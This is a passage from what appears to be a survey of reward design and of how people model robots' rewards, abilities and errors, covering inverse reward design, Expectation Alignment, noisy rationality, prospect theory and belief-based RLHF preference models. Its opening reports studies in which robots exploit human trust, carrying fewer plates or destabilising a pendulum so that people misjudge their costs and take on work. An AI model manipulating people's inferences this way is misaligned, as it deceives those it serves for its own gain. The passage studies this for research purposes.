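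The inference also leaves people open to manipulation. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot that can carry two plates at a time but brings only one. Its true penalty for carrying plates is 0.2 times the square of their number. Suppose a person initially thinks that any multiplier up to 1.5 is equally likely, and trusts that the robot isn't trying to influence her. When it brings one plate, she concludes that the multiplier lies between 1/3 and 1, so her average estimate is about 0.67, more than three times the true value. She then carries two plates herself. Compared with what would happen if she knew the true penalty, the robot's total reward rises from 2.4 to 2.8 and hers falls from 4 to 2.

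Losey and Sadigh also asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start so that people would take over. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each robot shared their goal of keeping the pendulum upright. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.60 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the disruptive one. They were about equally confident that they understood the two robots. They were wrong to doubt that the disruptive robot shared this goal, but right to suspect that it had another objective, because its reward function also favoured getting them involved.

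### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot faces the opposite problem when it has a written reward and must infer the wanted one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solution, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she wants in the environment she has in mind:

P(written reward | wanted reward) ∝ exp(β × average wanted reward of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

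Here β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot combines this formula with a prior belief about what designers want to get a probability for each reward the designer might want.

Alice's training environment contained no lava, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. The lack of a lava penalty is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The robot remains uncertain whether she minds it, and avoids lava if it also plans cautiously.

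Alice overlooked something, but she correctly predicted what the robot would do on grass and dirt. Inverse reward design relies on such predictions being right, because its robot knows which environment the designer had in mind and assumes that her reward works well there. The robot's reasoning is less reliable when the designer is wrong about what the robot's actions do.

### Expectation Alignment

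Mechergui and Sreedharan developed their framework, Expectation Alignment, for designers who may be wrong in this way. They see a written reward as a person's attempt to bring about certain behaviour, and they judge it by whether that behaviour follows. They represent what she is hoping for as an expectation set. Each element consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equals" or "is greater than", and a number between 0 and 1. Together these limit how often the agent visits the states, with later visits counting for less. If the delivery robot's owner wants it to reach the customer's door and never enter the river, her expectation set is:

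⟨{door}, >, 0⟩ and ⟨{river}, =, 0⟩

These are both requirements and predictions, because the owner wants the robot to meet them and believes that the reward she wrote will make it do so. Mechergui and Sreedharan claim only that the notation can express what people have in mind, not that people think of such numbers.

The framework separates the person's beliefs about the task, including its dynamics, from the robot's model of the task. A planning function, which corresponds to C in the earlier formula, returns every policy she thinks the robot might choose for a given reward function.

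A reward function is *human-sufficient* if, given a person's beliefs about the task, every policy she thinks the robot might choose would meet all her expectations. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if, in the robot's model, at least one policy that is optimal for the robot fails to meet at least one of those expectations. So a person can write exactly the reward she intended and still misspecify it. She may be wrong about what the robot's actions do, which policy it will choose, or whether a policy meets her expectations, which is easy to misjudge when outcomes are uncertain.

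### The two switches

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a robot can press one of two switches, A or B. A leads to an unsafe state and B to a safe one, and the robot can't act any further in either. The supervisor wants the robot to reach the safe state but wrongly believes that A leads there.

In their notation, a reward is for taking an action in a state. Since the robot can't act after pressing a switch, the supervisor can only choose the rewards for pressing A and pressing B.

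| Written reward | What she predicts | Does she accept it? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| More for A | Presses A, reaches the safe state | Yes | Presses A, reaches the unsafe state |
| More for B | Presses B, reaches the unsafe state | No | Presses B, reaches the safe state |
| The same for both | Could press either | No | Could press either |

The only reward she accepts leads to the outcome she wants to avoid. This example proves their Theorem 1, which states that for some combinations of human beliefs, robot model and expectation set, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The theorem still holds if the person considers only some of the optimal policies. She might then accept equal rewards because she assumes that the robot will press A. Pressing A would also be optimal for the robot, but it leads to the unsafe state.

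Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a single "true" reward that holds in both models. They say this rules out methods that look for one, such as inverse reward design.

### Rewards for outcomes

The example depends on what the reward can be assigned to. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses reward functions that depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. Suppose the supervisor gives a reward of 1 for ending in the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one. She predicts that the robot will press A and reach the safe state, so she accepts the reward. The robot knows how the switches work, so it presses B instead and reaches the safe state. The reward is right under both her model and the robot's, even though she is wrong about which switch the robot will press.

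Mechergui and Sreedharan's proof therefore works only if the robot can't act in the end states, a rule missing from their general definitions. If the robot could even wait in the safe state, the supervisor could reward it for waiting there, and the counterexample would fail.

Rewards for states also work in a wider range of cases. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach one place and never enter certain others, and this is possible both in her model and in the robot's. If each model has finitely many states and actions, she can give a reward of 1 for the goal and a large penalty for each forbidden state. If the penalty is large enough, any policy that risks entering a forbidden state is worse than a safe policy in both models, so every optimal policy reaches the goal with some probability and avoids the forbidden states. Tulli and colleagues show how to extend this to places that the robot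 must visit along the way. They add to the state a record of which required places the robot has visited, and reward reaching the goal only if it has visited them all.

However, the theorem can hold for outcomes when people care about degrees of risk. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants at least some parcels to arrive and the robot to get stuck on no more than 30 per cent of trips. The robot can also stay at the depot, where it ends up if it turns back.

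| Route | What she believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Icy | Arrives 0.2, gets stuck 0.2, turns back 0.6 | Arrives 0.6, gets stuck 0.4 |
| Long | Always turns back | Arrives 0.2, turns back 0.8 |

Suppose arriving adds *a* to the reward, getting stuck subtracts *c*, and ending at the depot adds nothing. Under her beliefs, only the icy route meets her requirements, and the robot prefers it to staying at the depot only if 0.2*a* − 0.2*c* > 0, which means *a* > *c*. In reality, only the long route meets her requirements, and the robot prefers it to the icy one only if 0.2*a* > 0.6*a* − 0.4*c*, which means *c* > *a*. No reward that scores only how the trip ends can satisfy both conditions, because such a reward trades arriving off against getting stuck at a fixed rate, whereas she has set a limit on getting stuck.

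Mechergui and Sreedharan are right that the reward a person would endorse as an instruction may differ from the one that would get her what she wants. But in the two-switch example, she prefers the safe state throughout and is mistaken about which switch leads to it, so the example doesn't show that she has no stable reward over outcomes.

The example doesn't rule out inverse reward design either. The method could use the supervisor's mistaken model as its training environment and consider only rewards for outcomes. It would then infer from her written reward for pressing A that she wants the safe state, and the robot would press B. If the method considered only rewards for pressing switches, the robot would press A. If it considered both, it couldn't tell from her written reward whether she cares about the switch or where it leads, and the robot would have to ask her.

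*BASIS* (2026) examines similar cases with AI assistants. In one, a user sees an error message about a missing software module and asks for help based on a mistaken diagnosis. To achieve her goal, which doesn't depend on the diagnosis, the assistant has to recognise the mistake and switch to the correct software environment.

A person may also discover her mistake by watching the robot. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight self-driving car projects whose researchers described their reward design had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. A supervisor who did the same with the switches would see the robot reach the unsafe state and could then reward B instead. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a more systematic check, which measures how closely a person's preferences between possible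 behaviours match those implied by the written reward. This check could expose the mix-up if the supervisor saw where each switch led, but not if she had to judge the presses without seeing where they led.

### Asking about the gaps

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm works backwards from the written reward to the person's expectations. It assumes that the robot already knows her beliefs about the task, that she predicts an optimal policy, and that her expectations consist only of states to visit and states to avoid. The algorithm works as follows:

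1. It finds every state that no optimal policy visits in her model. These are the candidates for states she wants the robot to avoid. If an optimal policy did visit a forbidden state, she would not have accepted the reward.
2. It finds every state that all optimal policies visit in her model. These are the candidates for states she wants the robot to visit.
3. It looks for a policy in the robot's model that visits all the candidate goals and avoids all the candidate forbidden states.
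4. If it can't find one, it asks her about a state that causes a conflict, such as "do I need to avoid this?" It updates the candidates with her answer and tries again.

The algorithm stops when it finds a policy, establishes that none exists or has no states left to query. It doesn't assume that the states with high rewards are the user's goals, because people also use rewards to guide an agent along the way, and may leave out states they think the agent will certainly reach or never reach.

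Each search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. One constraint in the published version needs correcting. It requires visits to a candidate goal, plus an allowance for missing it, to total at least zero, which is true of every policy. The minimum has to be positive to make the robot visit the goals.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, each with four grid sizes and five random versions of each size. The simulated person was always wrong about something, such as the location of obstacles or the existence of a moving walkway. They compared the algorithm with a simplified form of inverse reward design and with an earlier method that asks about side effects. The earlier method solved no problems within the 30-minute limit. The table gives average results for the largest grid of each kind.

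| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by simplified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

The number of questions is small for grids with up to 144 squares. Mechergui and Sreedharan say their method never chooses a policy that violates an expectation, but this guarantee depends on the person's answers. In the tests, the program took the answers directly from the correct list.

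The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative because it used a simplified version of the method. This version gave a high reward to every candidate goal and a negative one to every candidate forbidden state, without calculating how likely the person was to want each possible reward. It also couldn't ask questions, although *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) had proposed a variant that could. Its failures don't illustrate Theorem 1 either. In these tests the person wanted the robot to reach one goal and avoid certain states, and rewards were attached to states. Therefore, whenever the robot could do what she wanted, some reward was right in both models, but the simplified method didn't find it.

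A person who is only noisily rational may have had a suboptimal policy in mind. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an extension that also covers policies she is reasonably likely to choose. More states then become candidates, so the robot may have to ask more questions.

Tulli and colleagues relax the assumption that the robot knows the person's beliefs. Their method starts with a set of models that the person might have and finds the bottlenecks in each one, which are states that the agent must pass through to reach the goal. She might want the agent to visit these states, like the tourist's landmarks, but not think to mention them. If the agent can't visit all of them, it asks which ones she cares about, choosing its questions to keep their expected cost low.

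Real people may find such questions harder to answer than simulated people do. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tried to find out by having participants teach a robot to carry a mug while keeping it away from a laptop and a person, among other aims. The robot's initial reward left one of these aims underspecified, and participants answered ten comparison questions for each task. The study was also designed to test whether explaining a question makes it easier to answer. Questions can also change what people believe about the robot. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) starts from the idea that people use a robot's questions to infer what it has learned. For example, an owner who hears "do I need to avoid the walkway?" may realise that the robot can use the walkway.

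## Noisy rationality and systematic planning errors

Even a person who is right about a robot's reward function and dynamics can expect the wrong behaviour if she has a computational bias. The delivery robot's owner may know that the icy route has a 0.1 chance of getting the robot stuck, but weigh that chance as if it were 0.25. She then values the icy route at 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5 and the dry one at 7, so she expects the robot to take the dry one. The noisy-rationality formula cannot represent this systematic error, because it treats every departure from the best option as random.

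Much of the evidence comes from people choosing for themselves. It applies to their expectations of robots only if they plan for a robot the way they plan for themselves, and the studies of choice below don't test that.

### Where the formula comes from

Robotics borrowed the formula from the study of choice. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom which implies that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its desirability. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) explains that noisy rationality follows if desirability is the exponential of reward. Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula in 2008, when they used the maximum-entropy principle to infer rewards from demonstrations. A year later, cognitive scientists proposed a theory of how people infer each other's goals, called inverse planning. The passenger who judged whether her car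 was aggressive or defensive was reasoning this way.

The formula is popular in robotics largely because it is simple, with one number for how noisy a person is. It also allows for mistakes. If a program assumed that people never err, one wrong turn on the way to the kitchen would permanently rule out the kitchen as the person's goal, whereas under noisy rationality the kitchen only becomes less likely. The formula also applies to several kinds of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations and comparisons as noisily rational choices from different sets of options.

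*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the formula describes an inability to pick the best option. It does not explain how people learn, so to represent someone who improves with practice, the paper also has to assume that her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones.

A recent use is in robot arms for people with motor impairments. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, describe an arm that the user steers with a joystick while the robot works out which object she wants. For each candidate object, the robot assumes that

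P(joystick movement | goal) ∝ exp(β × (progress towards the goal − cost of effort))

and updates its beliefs about the goal after each movement. The robot then applies the same formula to its own movements. It favours one that would be far more probable for a person reaching for the tissue than for a person reaching for the cup, so that the user can see which object it has in mind. The formula therefore stands in both for how she acts and for how she reads the robot. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, Liu and colleagues found that users understood the robot's beliefs better than with standard shared control, and had to steer less. Noise is a reasonable model of a shaky hand on a joystick. It is less suited to errors of reasoning.

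### Why it can't represent a reliable mistake

For any two options A and B, the formula implies

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (value of A − value of B))

If A is worth more and β is positive, the exponent is positive and the ratio is greater than 1. The better option is therefore always more probable, however small β is. A negative β would make the worse option more probable in every choice, so it would not describe a person who errs only about ice.

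Suppose the owner who overweights the risk expects the dry route nine times out of ten. A program given her reward function and the true dynamics calculates a value of 8 for the icy route and 7 for the dry one, so it gives the dry route a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(β)), which is at most 0.5. Her answers are most probable when β is 0, so the program models her as guessing at random, although she is highly predictable.

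If she also gets some decisions right, the fitted β is a compromise. Suppose she expects the better option 90 per cent of the time in dry weather and 20 per cent of the time in icy weather, with equally many cases of each and the same difference in value. The best-fitting β gives the better option a probability of 0.55 in all weathers, which is far too low for dry weather and far too high for icy weather.

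A program that fixes β in advance and estimates something else will attribute the error to whatever it estimates. If it estimates rewards, it could infer that the owner attaches an extra penalty of 1.5 to driving on ice. If it estimates beliefs, it could infer that she thinks the chance of getting stuck is 0.25. Either inference reproduces her values of 6.5 and 7 exactly.

The ranking argument applies only to the values in the exponent. In some versions, these values already allow for slips the person will make later, so the best option for a perfect planner may rank lower. The argument also applies only to single options, not to groups. If the map shows three nearly identical dry roads, each worth 7, and an icy road worth 8, then at β = 1 the combined probability of the dry roads is 0.52. But that result depends on how the modeller counts roads, and would be the same if the owner reasoned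 perfectly.

Whether errors are noise or bias also affects how a machine should help. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider a robot that decides how many options to offer a noisily rational person. More options let her reach more goals, but also give her more chances to pick the wrong one. The best number is about (exp(β) − 1) / (ζ − 1), where ζ > 1 sets how much the robot favours goals she can attain reliably. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, it should offer about six. Offering fewer options makes sense when someone picks wrongly at random, but someone who always overrates the first option would do better if the options were reordered.

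### Risk aversion and overweighted probabilities

Given a choice between a certain $100 and an 80 per cent chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use this example to argue that robots should expect such choices. They replace the true rewards and probabilities with distorted ones from cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice by Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky. A gain R counts as R^a and a loss of the same size as −λR^b, where a and b are between 0 and 1. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. A probability p counts as

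w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where a g below 1 inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. (With several possible outcomes, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities.) At g = 0.7, for example, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 11 per cent and an 80 per cent chance as about 68 per cent. Even if such a person takes the money at face value, the gamble is worth only about $88 to her. Kwon and colleagues then put the distorted values into the usual exponential formula. The option she thinks is better is still the more probable one, but it may no longer be the one that is actually better.

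In their first study, 30 online participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket, and if they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The chance of a red light was 95 per cent in one version and 5 per cent in another. Participants sometimes learned the chance directly, sometimes had to infer it from what had happened to earlier drivers, and sometimes had no information. They had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

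Most participants stopped in every condition, although stopping was the better choice only when the light would probably turn red. The two models fitted about equally well in the 95 per cent version (p = 0.67), but the risk-aware model fitted much better in the 5 per cent version (p < 0.001). In a follow-up with simulated drivers, only the risk-aware model could also fit those who sped towards a light that was likely to turn red.

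The second study involved stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 21. Kwon and colleagues report in a later workshop version of the paper that 84 per cent of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. On a logarithmic measure of error, where lower is better, the noisily rational model scored −1.3 and the risk-aware model scored −8.7. If the logarithm is natural, a model that gave each tower an even chance would score about −1.4, so the fitted noisily rational model gave the two towers nearly even odds, as the ranking argument predicts.

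Ten people then built towers with the robot in a laboratory, and chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The robot that assumed noisy rationality prepared for the unstable tower and often reached for a cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues report both differences as significant at the 0.05 level, although the difference in distance (t = 2.24 with 9 degrees of freedom) just misses that level on a two-sided test.

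These mistakes had small consequences for the people who made them. Choosing the stable tower lowered the score by one point on average, and in driving trials where one option was clearly better, participants chose it 93 per cent of the time. But a robot that reaches for the wrong cup gets in the way even when the difference in points is small.

The studies are better evidence against noisy rationality than for prospect theory. The very low p-values for model fit seem to come from comparing 30 repeated fits of each model, not from comparing people, so they don't show how much the result would vary with other participants. The risk-aware model also has six adjustable parameters and the noisily rational model has one, so the risk-aware model can easily match a single proportion of tower choices. Kwon and colleagues warn that their risk-aware model could overfit when data are scarce. Participants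 who simply disliked watching towers fall would have produced the same proportion.

### What a biased person can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan studied a wider range of errors in *Human irrationality*. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

V(s) = maximum over actions of the average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Each bias changes one part of it.

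| Bias | What changes in the equation |
|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | A weighted average, which favours better actions, replaces the maximum |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes become more probable, or less |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes become more certain |
| Prospect bias | Large rewards count for less, and losses may count for more than gains |
| Extremal | The highest reward along the way matters more than the total |
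| Short-sightedness | Later rewards count for too little, or for nothing after a few steps |

A program that ignores a person's short-sightedness can infer the wrong rewards. In one grid, a small reward lies close by and a larger one further off. A person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the near one and walks to it. A program that assumes she is noisily rational infers that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one. According to Chan, Critch and Dragan, wrongly treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than learning nothing from her.

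A program that knows a person's bias may learn more from her than from a perfect planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They simulated people with each bias at various strengths and calculated how much probability an ideal observer would assign to the true reward function after watching 3, 15 or 30 steps. For every bias except prospect bias, at least one strength led to better inference than perfect rationality, given enough data. This comparison favours the biases because it uses the best strength of each. Many other strengths made inference worse. The best setting for the illusion of control describes the opposite error, in which all possible outcomes seem almost equally likely whatever their true chances.

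A biased person's actions can reveal more about what she values than a perfect planner's, because a perfect planner often acts the same way under many different rewards. On another grid, the perfect planner always went round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards. Someone who looked only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth anything, so an observer could tell from her path whether it had any value.

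The driving simulation had four candidate reward functions. Log loss is about 1.386 for someone who guesses among four equally likely candidates, and about 0.693 when only two are left. It was 0.690 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.824 for five steps and 1.383 for seven. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two cars, so watching them revealed almost nothing about which reward function they had. Drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

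Noise can be informative for the same reason. Suppose that a delivery is worth either 5 or 10 to the owner, and she drives the robot herself. The icy route is better in both cases, so a perfect planner always takes it. A noisily rational owner with β = 1 takes it 82 per cent of the time if a delivery is worth 5 and 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 10. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some problems an observer can learn nothing about the reward from a perfect planner's policy but can identify it completely from a noisily rational planner's policy. The proof assumes that the observer knows the policy's exact probabilities, which would take infinitely many observations to learn.

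All the people in this work were simulated, and in these comparisons the program had an exact model of how each one erred. The results therefore show what a bias could reveal to an observer with such a model. Real people's biases may not make their wishes easier to infer, because real people have several biases at once and nobody has a complete description of them.

### How people interpret other agents' mistakes

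The noisy-rationality formula has also served as a model of the observer, who supposedly expects others to act almost optimally apart from occasional slips. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested whether people also allow for bad planning. In their alternative model, the observer assumes that an agent

1. has a goal, which it may temporarily confuse with a similar one;
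2. searches for a plan until it reaches the goal or uses up a limited, randomly drawn budget;
3. carries out the plan, with an occasional wrong action;
4. plans again when the plan runs out or no longer applies.

In the first experiment, participants watched an agent move through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one video, the agent used its key on the first of two doors on the way to the red gem and got stuck at the second. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it unlocked the first door, although it could no longer get there. The noisily rational model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. Across 16 videos and 18 participants, the bounded-planning model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average judgements.

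Alanqary and colleagues tried six values of the noise parameter for the noisily rational model, from 0.125 to 4. The lowest value fit best in this experiment. As with the owner who overrates ice, the model could account for bad plans only by treating behaviour as close to random.

In the second experiment, 27 participants guessed which word an agent was spelling with lettered blocks. When it stacked "paer", they recognised a misspelt "pear", while the noisily rational model rated "reap" more likely because it took fewer moves to reach. The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with people's judgements. The noisily rational model did about as well when the agent quickly corrected its planning mistakes, perhaps because an agent that undoes one or two moves looks much like one that has made a random error.

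People may not be aware that they are making these allowances. When asked, they noticed a mistake 81 per cent of the time in the maze and 70 per cent with the blocks, but identified a wrong action as wrong only 20 per cent of the time.

Observers' reasoning is also limited. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models an observer who thinks of only a few goals that fit what the agent has just achieved, then discards those that would make its earlier actions irrational. This model predicted people's guesses better than exact inference over hundreds of goals, with a fraction of the computation. It also explained why misleading early cues lead people to infer the wrong goal. These errors are systematic because the same cue misleads different observers in the same way.

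Predicting an agent is harder still when it is also predicting you. *EnactToM* (2026) summarises experiments in which people reasoned about each other to a limited depth, which varied from person to person. Even people who could fully take a partner's point of view fell back on their own under mental load. Someone who reasons one step too few may expect a robot to keep going when it has anticipated her and will stop. More noise in the formula would make her less sure of that prediction but wouldn't explain why she made it.

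### Alternatives to the formula

Some alternatives to the standard formula correct how it treats similar options. Bobu and colleagues divide each path's weight, exp(reward), by a measure of how many similar paths there are. In their experiment, participants chose between routes around an obstacle. With one route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there, and 41 per cent went left. For this group, the standard formula predicted 23 per cent and the corrected one 47.5 per cent. The result differed significantly from the standard prediction but not from the corrected one, though data from 37 people can't establish that the correction is exactly right. For the delivery robot, the correction would count the three similar dry roads as about one, lowering their combined probability from 0.52 to 0.27.

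People may also be unable to tell two options apart. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a model in which a person may decline to choose when the difference in value is too small for her to notice. If she has to choose anyway, her answer is noise. This model represents uncertainty more faithfully than a low β, but doesn't explain why she would reliably prefer the worse option.

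Predicting systematic errors requires a model of what causes them. Research on computational rationality treats mistakes as the result of sound methods used with limited resources, such as time to think. *More Than Irrational* (2025) adds limited memory. A program with such a model can predict when a person will make a mistake, for example because she saw the relevant fact long ago. But the program has to assume the right limit, and each limit added to the model adds another possible explanation for the same behaviour.

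A simpler option is to keep the formula and vary β. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice between two answers. The program then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. A comparison that looks unbiased gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0. In tests where three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, training with this adjustment made language models less likely to prefer biased answers.

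Since β never becomes negative, the program can ignore a biased comparison but can't infer that the person wanted the other answer. It has to learn what she wants from the comparisons she got right. If everyone makes the same mistake about a certain kind of question, a program that detected every mistake would have almost nothing left to learn from on that subject.

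## Beliefs about how capable the agent is

Attributed ability is how well a person thinks an agent chooses and carries out its actions. This belief can be wrong even if the person is right about the dynamics and the agent's reward function.

Suppose the delivery robot's icy route ends at a junction, where a left turn leads to the customer and a right turn leads into a snowdrift. The owner knows where each turn leads, the robot's reward function, and its 0.1 chance of getting stuck on the ice. The robot always turns left, but she thinks it turns right four times in ten. She therefore puts its chance of arriving at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and values the icy route at 5.4 − 1 = 4.4. The dry route is worth 7, so she prefers that the robot take it, although the icy route is really worth 8.

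This resembles a mistake about dynamics, because she expects too many failures. But she already knows the roads, so learning more about them wouldn't change her mind, whereas watching the robot turn left a few dozen times probably would.

### Three ways to model a comparison

In RLHF, people often compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a clip may end before the agent has finished its task. Dandekar and colleagues propose that a person's preference then depends on what she thinks the agent will do next. They compare three models of that preference, which differ only in how they calculate the score that each clip gets in the noisy-rationality formula.

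| Preference model | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ γᵗ r(t) |
| Regret | Σ γᵗ A*(s, a) |
| Belief-based | Σ γᵗ A_belief(s, a) |

Each sum runs over the steps t of the clip, r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor. A is the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than what a given policy would have done. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy, and V(s) is the expected total if it follows the policy from state s onward. The regret model uses an optimal policy, while the belief-based model uses the policy that the person thinks the agent will have after training.

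If every action has only one possible outcome, most of the terms in a sum of advantages cancel out, which leaves

score = rewards in the clip + discounted value of the last state − value of the first state

When both clips start in the same state, the value of that state makes no difference, so the models differ only in what they add to the rewards in the clip. The partial-return model adds nothing, the regret model adds what a perfect agent would earn after the clip ends, and the belief-based model adds what the person expects this agent to earn after it ends.

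The car choosing between a quick cliff road and a slow inland road shows how much this matters. Suppose that arriving adds 10 to the reward, each minute of driving subtracts 1, and going over the cliff subtracts 50. The cliff road takes two minutes and the inland road six. A person watches the first minute of each drive and thinks the car on the cliff road has a one in ten chance of going over in the second minute. With β = 1 and no discounting, the three models give the following predictions.

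| Preference model | Score of cliff clip | Score of inland clip | Probability of preferring the cliff clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Regret | −1 + 9 = 8 | −1 + 5 = 4 | 0.98 |
| Belief-based | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 5 = 4 | 0.12 |

The 3 in the last row is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 1. The two roads are equally good if the chance of an accident is one in fifteen, so a person's preference depends on whether she thinks the car's chance of an accident is above or below that.

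The person teaching the car can overestimate or underestimate how well it will drive once trained. If the trained car goes over the cliff one time in ten but she assumes it drives perfectly, she will teach it to take a road worth 2 instead of one worth 4. If it never goes over but she doubts its driving, she will teach it to take a road worth 4 instead of one worth 8.

Dandekar and colleagues describe two ways the car might fail. It might be unable to reproduce the drive in the clip, or it might drive badly after the clip ends. When each action has only one outcome, their formula covers only bad driving after the clip, because the values of the states in between cancel out. A clip of the car completing the cliff road safely would score 8, however badly the person thought the car usually steered. A real person might think the car had been lucky and still prefer the inland road.

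### The ideal belief

Dandekar and colleagues argue that it is usually wrong to judge an agent's actions on the assumption that it will go on to act perfectly. They consider every possible way of labelling a fixed set of clip pairs, and the policy that training would produce from each. An ideal belief is one that leads a person to give the labels that produce the best of these policies.

A person comparing an agent's behaviours should ideally assume that the agent will act perfectly if comparisons are unlimited, the labels have no noise and the agent can learn any policy. Training rarely meets these conditions. The number of comparisons is limited, the agent's network may be too simple to represent the best policy, and its motors may not carry out its commands exactly. A person who assumes perfection may then recommend actions that work well only if the agent makes no mistakes later.

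Their main theorem limits how much a wrong belief can cost. Let δ be the difference between the value that the person assigns to one action in one state and the value under the ideal belief. Then

J(her labels) ≥ J(ideal labels) − δ / (1 − γ)

where J is the average total reward, with later rewards discounted, of the policy that results from training. If γ is 0.9, an error of 2 can cost at most 20.

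The proof relies on the fact that a wrong belief does harm only if it makes a worse action look like the best one in that state. The error must then be at least as large as the real difference in value between the two actions, so each visit to the state reduces value by at most δ. The discounted number of visits can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ), which gives the bound. When the person is wrong about several states, the bound uses her largest error. A sharper version weights each error by how often the agent visits the state, so an error about a rarely visited state adds little to the bound.

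The theorem assumes that each clip contains a single action, that the labels contain no noise, and that training produces a policy that follows every label. It also assumes that the agent stores its choice for each state separately. A neural network doesn't, so a label about one state can change what the agent does in others.

The way the theorem measures error is also a problem. The proof works if the ideal belief accurately describes the trained agent, but Dandekar and colleagues count any belief that leads to the best policy as ideal, and measure δ from the nearest one. In another of their examples, an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a risky one that leads to a state where it either wins or loses. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and the trained agent would always win. Someone who thinks it has a 51 per cent chance of winning will still prefer the risky option,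 so her belief counts as ideal, while someone who thinks the chance is 49 per cent will prefer the safe one. At γ = 0.9, the values they assign to the risky option differ by only 0.036, so the theorem would limit the loss to 0.36, but the actual loss is 0.9.

### The grid experiment

Dandekar and colleagues also used a simulation to measure how much a labeller's wrong beliefs harm an agent's performance. The agent moved around a grid of 49 squares with a reward of 200 at the goal and a penalty of 200 on each of two cliff squares. It took a random action with probability ε, whatever it had learned. The simulated labeller knew how the grid worked but thought this probability was ε′. Her labels followed the belief-based formula, and the agent learned from them. The table gives the agent's average return after training, so higher is better.

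| Labeller's belief (ε′) | Agent with ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents, although at ε = 0.3 its 95 per cent confidence interval slightly overlaps the one for a belief in perfect control. For the other agent, with ε = 0.1, assuming perfect control gave more than twice the return of the correct belief. Returns don't fall steadily as the belief gets further from the truth. When half the agent's actions were random, a labeller who believed that a tenth were random led to a lower return than one who believed that none were.

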